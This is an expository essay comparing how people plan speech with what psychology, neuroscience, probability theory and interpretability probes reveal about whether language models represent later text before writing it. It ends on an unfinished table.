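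The subway question resembles the late version, because Sita can't look for a route until she hears "NYU". Her answer is also longer than the single words and short phrases that answered the quiz questions, and a whole set of directions is harder to have ready than "James Bond".

### How much of the sentence is ready

Ferreira and Swets tested whether people wait for a complete answer before they speak. They showed 96 students sums such as 21 + 26. One group answered only "forty-seven", a second "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third "The answer is forty-seven". When the sum involved no carrying, all three groups waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking, even though the third group could have started at once with "The answer is", which fits any sum, and calculated while talking. Difficult digits in either column delayed the start by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds but had little effect on how long the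 students then took to say the answer.

In a second experiment, students had to start speaking before a shrinking bar ran out and the computer beeped. All of them used "The answer is", and on the same sums they started after about 0.63 seconds. They were as accurate as before, with 96% correct. They stretched out "The answer is" on difficult sums, which means that they were still calculating as they spoke. They also started 26 ms later when the ones column was difficult, so even in a hurry they had done some work on the last word of the sentence before they began to speak.

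Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose how far ahead to plan. A speaker can start saying "The answer is forty-seven" before or after finishing the calculation, and a transcript would look the same in both cases.

A description of an event has more parts than the answer to a sum. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the eyes say about speaking*, tracked people's eyes as they described pictures of simple events. At first, speakers' eyes moved much like those of people who only had to understand the event. Griffin and Bock infer that speakers quickly grasped what was happening and used this to choose the subject of the sentence. Speakers then looked at each thing less than a second before naming it. *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation* reports that people usually divide their gaze between the characters for the first 400 to 600 ms, then look at them in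 the order in which they will mention them. If directions work in the same way, Sita has a rough idea of the whole trip but retrieves the name "West 4th Street" only just before she needs it.

Gaze is an indirect measure, though, and speakers don't always start with the whole event. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) review studies in which people describing several objects had sometimes planned only one when they began. Such studies usually can't show whether the speaker had an incomplete message or a complete one without all the words. *Scope of Message Planning* reports that researchers also disagree about whether speakers plan the message and the sentence at separate times. Speakers may plan each piece of the message before the words for that piece, without planning the whole message first.

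### What neurons reveal before a word

Delays and eye movements show that someone is planning, but reveal little about what they plan to say. Recordings from single neurons can reveal more, because researchers can train a decoder on them to predict what a speaker is about to say, much as they train a probe on a language model's hidden states.

*Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients who were awake during brain surgery. In the half second before a patient said a word, 46.7% of the neurons carried information about its sounds. From this activity, a decoder could tell about 75% of the time whether the word contained a given type of sound, according to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. It did almost as well when the researchers left out cases where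 the previous word contained the same sound. Mostly different neurons carried information about sounds when the patients listened, so the neurons weren't simply responding to speech in general.

Half a second is enough for only one or two words, and the sounds of a word are a small part of an answer. In a newer study that covers meaning and grammar, Jing Cai and colleagues recorded 579 neurons in patients with epilepsy. The eight patients were talking freely about a wide range of topics (NIH, *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech*, 2026). Some neurons reflected the meaning of particular words, and others reflected how phrases combine into sentences. The signals appeared up to one second before a word (Grant, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, 2026).

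Such results are easy to over-interpret because each word in ordinary language is partly predictable from the words before it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, show that a listener's brain activity can therefore appear to predict the next word when it may only reflect earlier ones. The same problem could arise with speakers, since just before Sita says "Street", her brain activity will also reflect "West 4th". Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding words during sentence production*, avoided part of the problem by training decoders while patients named single pictures, with no neighbouring words to learn from, and then applying them while the patients spoke sentences. The patterns for the six words also appeared when they spoke sentences, which shows that sentences use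 the same word representations but doesn't show how far ahead people plan.

The brain areas that control the mouth seem to prepare only a short stretch of speech in advance. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) studied two people with speech impaired by ALS, a disease that causes paralysis. Before the participants tried to say a nonsense word, the researchers could decode all three of its consonants. In another task, the participants heard three-word sequences made from "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" and prepared to repeat them. The researchers could decode the first word in advance, but did no better than chance on the second and third.

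But a participant who has just heard three words and is about to repeat them must be storing all three somewhere. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues suggest that other brain areas hold plans for several words, and they caution that people with ALS may plan less far ahead because they pause longer between words. Failing to find an answer in one part of a brain, or at one layer of a network, is therefore weak evidence that the brain or network doesn't hold it anywhere.

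These recordings show that upcoming speech is decodable from the brain but, without interventions, not that the decoded information was causally used.

### Content without the word

People sometimes know what they mean but can't find the word. Roger Brown and David McNeill studied this in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966) by reading students the definitions of rare words such as "sextant". Some students felt they were about to remember the word but couldn't produce it. When these students guessed its first letter, they were right more than half the time, and they often knew roughly how long the word was. In a 1997 study by Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues, Italian speakers who were stuck on a noun could usually give its grammatical gender. People can thus retrieve a word's meaning and grammar without retrieving all of its sound, as Levelt's model predicts.

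The definitions in these experiments gave people the meaning, so it's no surprise that they had it before the word. But this also happens when nobody gives them a definition. Sita might picture the station next to the basketball courts in Greenwich Village as part of her answer but be unable to name it. This is good evidence that people can have something in mind before they have the word for it, though it concerns single words and doesn't show that people complete a message before starting a sentence.

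Slips of the tongue also show a difference between what people mean and what they say. Georgia Tech's *When the Tongue Slips, the Eyes Have It* (2005) describes research by the psychologist Zenzi Griffin on people who look at a door and call it a window. People typically look at an object before naming it, so their gaze can show which object they meant even when they say the wrong word.

### Whether the words help to settle the message

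In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Levelt's model gives the message too much control over what is said. He argued that the model begins with a part of the mind that already knows what to say, and so leaves the hardest step unexplained. He proposed that many words and phrases become active at once, partly by chance, and compete to be spoken. Some fit what the speaker is inclined to say, and others suggest something new. In his account, the content and the wording take shape together, and the speaker may find out exactly what she thinks only by hearing herself say it.

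Dennett called this process "pandemonium". Levelt (1993) uses the same word for an earlier psychological theory, from 1969, in which each word in memory has its own detector that responds to evidence that the word is the right one.

One objection is that competition between words requires some basis for favouring one over another. If a process in Sita's mind favours "F" over "7" because the F goes directly to NYU, that process already carries information about the route. Dennett could reply that this information may be vague at first and become definite only as the words come. That would fit the students who started to say "The answer is" before they had finished the sum. Tip-of-the-tongue states are harder for him to explain if he means that content is never definite before the words are.

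The laboratory evidence is also a somewhat unfair test of Dennett's view, because a picture, a sum or a definition largely fixes what the speaker has to say. A question like "What is NYU like?" leaves people more room to discover their message while talking. Sita's question is closer to a quiz question because the subway map narrows down the answers, so the case that the speaker has a message before choosing the words is stronger.

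### How well people know why they gave an answer

Experiments suggest that people are often wrong about how they arrived at an answer, so their sense that they think of a route and then describe it may be mistaken.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe students who memorised word pairs and then named a laundry detergent. Among those whose list included "ocean" and "moon", about 20% said "Tide", compared with 10% of the others. When asked why, they rarely mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when asked.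 Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often don't observe the causes of their answers and instead give reasons that seem plausible.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that these effects are visible only in comparisons between groups, so no participant could have noticed them. This objection is partly right. If 10% of students say "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after memorising "ocean" and "moon" would have said it without the list, and for them "my mother uses it" may have been true. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they do so during the task, and that asking them for reasons afterwards invites guesses. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about what is in their minds, including their plans. Sita is therefore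 more reliable when she says "I was thinking of the F" than when she explains why she thought of it before the E.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran an experiment on what became known as choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases, many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices.

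This doesn't show that people invented their explanations of real choices. Little depended on the choice, and someone holding a photograph may simply describe what she sees. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but first had an interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps. The interviews may have given them better access to their decisions, or just helped them remember the face. Either way, a confident explanation is poor evidence of how someone reached an answer, and the same problem affects language models' explanations of their own arithmetic.

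A fair comparison therefore sets a lower standard for a language model than the story about Sita suggests. Someone who knows the way to NYU will often have a rough route in mind before she speaks, but she may still have to recall the station's name and choose most of her words, and she may be wrong about why she thought of that route. A model that hasn't settled its later words, or that explains its answer badly, is like her in those respects. It would differ from her if it began to recommend a train without any internal state representing where the train would take the traveller.

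## What can be proved about generating text token by token

Some limits on a language model follow from the generation loop itself, whatever network runs inside it. Basic probability theory shows that a process that picks "F" before it picks a station can give coherent answers as reliably as someone who has the whole route in mind, although in some cases the computation is infeasible.

### Whole answers from single tokens

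Suppose Sita answers the subway question in two tokens, a train and a station, and picks the whole answer before she speaks. She says "F West", for West 4th Street, 50% of the time and "R 8th" 40% of the time. The F also stops at Broadway-Lafayette Street, a short walk from NYU, so she says "F Broadway" the other 10% of the time.

A token-by-token process can match her exactly. It starts with "F" with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and with "R" otherwise. After "F", it continues with "West" with probability 5/6 and with "Broadway" with probability 1/6. After "R", it always continues with "8th". It therefore produces "F West" with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, as she does, and never produces "R West", a trip that doesn't exist.

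The same method works for any distribution over texts of any length, because of the chain rule of probability:

p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, which is what a language model computes. *Large Language Models* (2026) presents this formula as the basis of next-token prediction. A model that writes in order can therefore still give complete, coherent answers with exactly the right frequencies. The formula also means that nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a system chose a route first or chose a train and then worked out the station.

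*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) weighs this defence against the common objection that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. But such a model may still have learned a good plan, which a program that checks the text and backtracks could recover. The calculation also counts every departure from one exact text as an error, even though "You could take the F" is as good as "You can take the F". The objection is stronger when the network can't express the right distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, 2025) proves that next-token training can then amplify the mismatch by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

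### Two primes and their product

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that anyone can compute them in a reasonable time. Suppose a program picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the primes. This is easy because the program keeps the primes in memory while it prints the product.

A language model that has to print the product first cannot store the primes, because a random choice is kept only if it is in the text. When the model begins the first prime, it has only the product to work from. Its next-token probabilities are correct only if they favour the digits of the actual factors, so a model that did this task well could factor any such number if someone put the number in the text and let the model continue.

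The argument assumes that no efficient program can factor the product of two large random primes, except in a negligible fraction of cases. Nobody has proved this, but widely used encryption depends on it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states the result for sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are…". For long enough numbers, the output distribution of any efficient token-by-token model differs from the correct one by at least 0.99, on a scale where 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

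Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, give a general test for when this problem arises. They compare how uncertain each next token is, given the text so far, with how uncertain it looks to any efficient program. Once the product is written, only one pair of factors fits, so the factors aren't uncertain, but they look nearly random to a program that can't factor. An efficient token-by-token process can closely reproduce a distribution if and only if the sum of these differences over the whole text is small.

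Arnon and colleagues also calculate that a process with k bits of private memory outside the text can be replaced by one with no such memory that is roughly 2^k times as large. For ten bits, the replacement is about a thousand times as large, which might be feasible. Two large primes take hundreds or thousands of bits, and no network could be that much bigger. A model can get around the limit by writing the primes in a hidden chain of thought before it prints the product. The same method would help it keep a secret word in a guessing game.

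A model can still give directions to NYU. Once "F" is in the text, it is easy to work out where the F train goes, so the model loses little by not having stored a route when the program drew "F". The primes are hard because the choice that explains the first part of the text is hard to work out from that part alone.

Generating text with a particular ending can also be hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) considers texts that must satisfy a condition such as a rhyme or a fixed last word. Computing the exact probabilities of such texts can be intractable, even if each next-token probability is easy to compute. So a model that reliably reaches a chosen ending must rely on something more specific than the chain rule, such as learned regularities about which openings lead to that ending.

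### Why next-token training rewards information about later text

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why a hidden state might carry information about a station ten tokens away, even though training scores a model only on its next token. One of the paper's examples is a machine that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to infer where in the cycle the machine is.

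If the first two bits are "01", only one position fits, and the next bit is the random one. If they are "10", the machine is equally likely to have just printed its random bit or the fixed 0. The next bit is 0 with a probability of 0.5 after either "01" or "10". But the bit after that is certain to be 0 if the first two were "01", and has only a 0.25 probability of being 0 if they were "10". An observer who remembered only the probabilities for the next bit would lose this difference.

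What the observer needs is a belief state, a probability for each position the machine could be in. After each new token x, the belief in position j becomes

b′(j) = Σ_i b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that a machine in position i prints x and moves to j, and P(x) is the probability the observer gave to x beforehand.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from such machines and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the transformers' hidden states. One machine repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network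 had kept distinctions that made no difference to predicting the next token. No single layer held all of these distinctions, so the researchers had to combine the layers to find them.

Shai and colleagues argue that training rewards a model for keeping information that is irrelevant to the next token, because that information may affect a later prediction, and a model that has discarded it will then do worse. This follows strictly for recurrent networks, which carry forward only a summary of the past. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, so they offer the claim about transformers as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

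Two studies have since moved closer to ordinary language models. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden setting with eight values subtly altered its word choices. A probe on a small model trained on that text identified the current setting 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six existing models long sequences from 40 artificial machines. They read the belief states from the models' hidden states, and when they altered a belief state, the model's next-token predictions shifted to match. It is still unresolved whether the information beyond what is needed to predict the next token affects any later token.

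### Computing ahead or leaving a trace

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, for why a hidden state can help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes features to help with a later token, even though they are useless for the next one. Breadcrumbs are features that the network computes for the next token and that also help with later ones.

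To separate them, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Normally, training on an error at a late token adjusts the computation at that position and, through attention, at earlier positions. In what they call myopic training, they blocked the adjustments to earlier positions. The network could still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer shaped those states to help predict later tokens. If ordinary training gives better predictions than myopic training, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

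The first experiment used a task that calls for computing values before they are needed. A two-layer network received a stream of random numbers and usually had to repeat the latest one, but sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten. With ordinary training, the network computed the sine of each number as it arrived, before the sine was useful, and its error was close to zero. With myopic training, its error was not much lower than if it had always answered zero.

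In ordinary English the difference was small. The team trained versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and measured their average prediction error:

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Myopic training thus kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text available. For a model of that size, breadcrumbs explain most of the useful information in earlier states. But the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with size in a second family of models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is very small by today's standards, so the small gap in GPT-2 is poor evidence about current models.

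In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify a third way for such information to arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps predict the next token at one position, the network will also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. They found that this sharing and pre-caching led a model trained on moves in the board game Othello to represent squares that were irrelevant to the next move. Information about a later token in a hidden state is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training put it there to help predict that token.

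Newer evidence also suggests that predicting the next token and storing information for later compete for the same hidden state. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave the two jobs separate hidden states by adding an extra step before each prediction. Their largest model, with about 1.7 billion parameters, had an error of 2.39, against 2.46 for a standard one. A version with the extra step but no separation reached 2.41, so most of the gain came from the additional computation and about 0.02 from the separation, which suggests that the competition is real but mild.

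### When training fails to teach look-ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task in which next-token training teaches no look-ahead. The network receives a shuffled list of connections that form a star with several arms, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the network must choose the arm that leads to the goal. It could do so by starting at the goal and working back.

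During training, however, the network is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one. From the second step on, it can find the next point by looking up the previous point in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later steps about how to find the goal. It has to learn the whole search from the first step alone, where a method that is almost right scores no better than guessing.

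Networks trained on 200,000 examples fitted them perfectly but failed on new stars of the same shape. With five arms, they reached the goal about one time in five, the rate expected from picking an arm at random and following it to the end. This happened with transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and with Mamba, a different type of network. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of language models fits these results well. The networks start along some arm and continue coherently, but they have no representation of where they will end up to guide the first step.

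The training caused the failure, since the same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. They also learned it on some of the easier stars when the researchers hid the correct earlier steps during training. A model that writes a chain of thought could trace the path back from the goal before giving its answer.

Later work suggests that how far ahead a network represents its output depends on the task and the training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that networks trained on path-finding held a comparatively large amount of information about distant tokens, while networks trained on an artificial grammar mainly held information about the next few. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters did better on most tasks when they were also trained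 to predict the order of upcoming tokens than when they were trained only on the next token. Next-token training can therefore produce look-ahead but doesn't guarantee it, so answering a question like the one about NYU requires examining the model.

### Hidden states almost always determine the text

The obvious way to examine it is to train a probe on its hidden states, but a mathematical result makes success easier to come by than one might think. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. They reason as follows:

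1. Take any two different texts and measure the distance between their final hidden states. This distance depends on the network's weights.
2. The network combines only smooth operations, such as sums, products and exponentials. The squared distance is therefore a function that is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them.
3. One can construct weights for which the two states differ, so the first possibility is ruled out.
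4. Training starts from random weights, which fall in that small set with probability zero, and ordinary training steps don't move them into it.

The researchers also compared the final states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. They then wrote a program that recovers a text from its hidden states by trying possible tokens at each position. It reconstructed all 100 test texts of 20 tokens without an error. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports, however, that hidden states become harder to tell apart as texts get longer and as the computer rounds its numbers more coarsely.

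This adds to the worry that a powerful probe might work out the station itself. The hidden state at the end of the subway question determines the question, and the question together with a subway map determines which stations are good answers. Some function from the state to a good station must therefore exist, even for a network with random weights and no information about New York, because the theorem also covers untrained networks.

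But a state can determine an answer without making it easy to read. The product of two large primes determines the primes, but nobody can efficiently recover them from it. Likewise, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one text fits a given set of hidden states and that the hard part is finding it. Success with a simple probe is therefore still informative. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) left open how the recoverable information relates to the parts of the state that drive predictions.

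The theorem covers only what the text determines. If the model is equally likely to recommend the F and the R, no probe can predict from the state at the question mark which one the program will draw.

### Changing the loop

Researchers have also built models that generate text differently, which helps separate the effects of the generation loop from those of the network. Some feed the last layer's hidden vector back in as the next input, instead of a token, for several steps before they write any words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) called these vectors "continuous thoughts" in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*.

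A vector can give some weight to both "F" and "E", whereas a token has to be one or the other. When Hao and colleagues converted the vectors into words during logic puzzles, the first vector often spread its probability over several possible next steps, and later vectors favoured fewer. The choice became firmer over several steps. A model that must write a token at each step can't show this in its text. But without random draws, the question determines every vector, so the vectors give the model more room to compute but can't store a random choice such as the two primes.

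Diffusion language models can generate text out of order. A common type starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until no blanks are left. Such a model could fill in "West 4th Street" before "You can take". *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) presents this approach as an alternative for reasoning and planning, which it describes as a poor fit for next-token prediction.

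Being able to write tokens in any order makes a provable difference. Arnon and colleagues study a related process that can insert a token anywhere in the text. The task is easy for this process, even without private memory, because it can write the two primes first and then insert their product in front of them. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, though, they prove that the process still cannot sample some distributions that an ordinary program can.

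A diffusion model predicts every blank at every step, so one can also see when its answer stops changing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* that half the usual steps were enough to get the correct answer in up to 97% of cases on a test of school mathematics. The model can therefore predict the correct answer while much of the surrounding text is unfinished, although it may revise a prediction until the program makes it final.

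## Reading the coming answer from hidden states

An ordinary language model shows only the text it has written so far, whereas a diffusion model's unfinished answer is visible between steps. To find out whether an ordinary model already represents West 4th Street when it has only written "You can take the", researchers must look in its hidden states. Most have used probes and have found a surprising amount of information about places and upcoming text, but high probe scores are easier to get than they seem.

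### Training and testing a probe

To find out whether the station is decodable at the question mark of a subway question, researchers would:

1. Save the hidden state at the question mark of 5,000 questions, along with the station where each reply tells the traveller to get off.
2. Set aside 3,000 questions for training, 1,000 for choosing the best layer and size of probe, and 1,000 for the test.
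3. Train the probe. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one score per station, and training adjusts the matrix until the right station tends to score highest.
4. Count the test questions for which the probe names the right station.

Say the probe is right on 620 of the 1,000 test questions (I have invented all the numbers in this example).

A predictor that reads the hidden states names the right station 62% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common station. A predictor that sees only the words of the question gets 55%, because most trips to the same place end at the same few stations. Only the 7-point difference between the two predictors suggests that the network has worked out something that can't be predicted from the words alone.

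*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) treats the 55% as a floor and adds a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The ceiling here is below 100% because the model makes some of its choices at random. If it is 80%, the probe has recovered (62 − 55)/(80 − 55), or 28%, of the range between floor and ceiling. Garg tested this measure on small networks that learned to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about 80% of the range, so the lower score doesn't show that the networks had stopped representing the quantity.

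John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. Researchers replace the true labels with arbitrary ones, for instance by assigning a random station to each destination, and retrain the probe on them. If it does almost as well, much of its original score came from memorisation.

### Stored knowledge of places

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model has any memories of Jackson Heights or NYU. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested something close to this on Llama 2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of places, saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Such a probe is the matrix W that minimises

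‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the hidden state for a place, and the same row of Y holds that place's true coordinates. A penalty on large weights, set by λ, makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training places.

For places in New York City, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.36, accounting for 36% of the variation in the coordinates. In October 2026 Garg found that predicting the coordinates from the spelling of the names alone gives an R² of 0.33. A name containing "Bronx", for example, indicates roughly where the place is. The New York result is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 had learned the city's geography. It isn't evidence that the model hadn't learned it, either, and an average over many places reveals little about one as famous as NYU. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies in this way. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely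 explained others.

A different experiment seemed to show that a network can give good directions without a coherent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa and colleagues, describes transformers trained on routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The most accurate one, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that its routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added false streets only when they couldn't explain a route otherwise, but the map still included streets with physically impossible orientations. Adding random errors to correct routes didn't produce a similar map, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the false streets.

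Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. At one layer, they could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the network's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded in at least one ride by making the move that would reach the destination from there. The network therefore used the map in choosing its moves.

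Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the network losing track of its position. It stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping directions of the hidden state, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, a wrong one can become more active and favour a turn that is legal only there. This happened mostly on long trips unlike those in training. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. So illegal turns don't show that a network has no map, because it may have one and still lose track of where it is.

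The network didn't need to represent a whole route in advance, though. Beckmann and colleagues found that it combines knowledge of which turns are legal with a "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The result shows that next-token training can produce a map that the network uses, but this network learned only from turns, so the result doesn't establish what a chatbot has learned about the subway.

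Models can also encode facts that they fail to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open models factual questions and ranked possible answers in two ways, by the probability the model gave each answer and by a probe on its hidden states. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one ranks higher. For example, a ranking that puts the correct answer above three of four wrong ones scores 0.75. On average, the probe's rankings scored 40% higher than the probability rankings in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

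This probe was given each candidate answer before evaluating it, so the finding is more about recognising an answer than having one ready. People can likewise recognise the name of a station they couldn't recall. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a model's output reveals everything the model has stored.

### From the next few tokens to the whole reply

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked whether a single hidden state in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, contains information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" should be "New", and they wanted to know whether the state at "in" already contains information about "York".

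Their most successful method inserts the hidden state into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt, and checks whether that run continues with "New York". The prompt is ten vectors that they trained to bring out the information in the hidden state. With a state from the middle layers, the method predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a table that lists the most frequent next token for each token. Linear probes also beat the table, but by much less.

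The second run receives "New" before it must produce "York", so it can combine the state with a strong clue. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The method was right 95% of the time when the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, but only 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%. It scored no higher on names such as "New York" than on other text, so the information wasn't limited to stock phrases. But the test went only a few tokens ahead, whereas West 4th Street may be a dozen tokens away.

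Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for properties of the whole reply in the states a model computes from the prompt. Their probes predicted how long the reply would be, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct (labelled "confidence" in the paper). The probes beat random guessing on all of these, even when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. They also predicted the reply's length and the story's animal better than the models did when asked. Within a model family, the probes did better on larger models.

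Beating random guessing is a weak test, because a probe can predict a lot about the response from the prompt alone. A request for an essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a capital city, and a story that starts at a pond is more likely to feature a duck. A hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer from any model. The multiple-choice result is harder to explain this way. To predict the choice from the words alone, a probe would often have to solve the question, and Dong and colleagues found that probes with about 32 hidden units did as well as larger ones. Such a small probe is unlikely to have worked out the answers itself, so the language model had probably done some of the work before writing its explanation.

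In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object to saying that a model plans just because a probe can predict its later output from its hidden states. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict numbers far ahead, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them. They say a model plans only when it has a representation that causes it to write a later word and also shapes the words leading up to that word.

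Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment to test its result. A model read the first sentence of a children's story and had to continue with a sentence that introduced an animal. On Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original study, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and random guessing would score about 0.25. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every layer's state at the last token with the states from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states had determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal. It switched in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and usually the original animal still appeared.

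The experiment shows that the probe's success at the last token was poor evidence of what controlled the story. It doesn't rule out that the network represented the animal elsewhere, or across several positions, because it changed only one position and the model could still use the opening of the story through earlier states. A "small, curious" animal could as easily be a fox as a cat, so the model may well not have needed to represent a particular animal before generating the noun.

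### How far ahead the information reaches

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures this without training a probe to predict a label. The method compresses the hidden states computed from the prompt into one of a fixed number of codes, and does the same for the state that produces each later token. It then calculates how much one code reveals about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

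This quantity, the mutual information, is zero if the two codes are independent. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through two unknown points to a fixed goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second point than the first. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares this to working backwards from the goal. However, the prompt may simply leave less doubt about the second point because it is next to the goal. The codes also discard most of the detail in the hidden states, so the values are mainly useful for comparisons within one experiment.

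Results for ordinary prose are more mixed. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read the next paragraph from the hidden state at the blank line before it in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. In one method, they inserted that state into a run of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the state to a vector that a separate program turns into text. For comparison, they let the model continue from the first five tokens of the real paragraph and, separately, from the full earlier text.

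| What the reconstruction starts from | Similarity to the real paragraph | Shares at least moderate detail |
|---|---|---|
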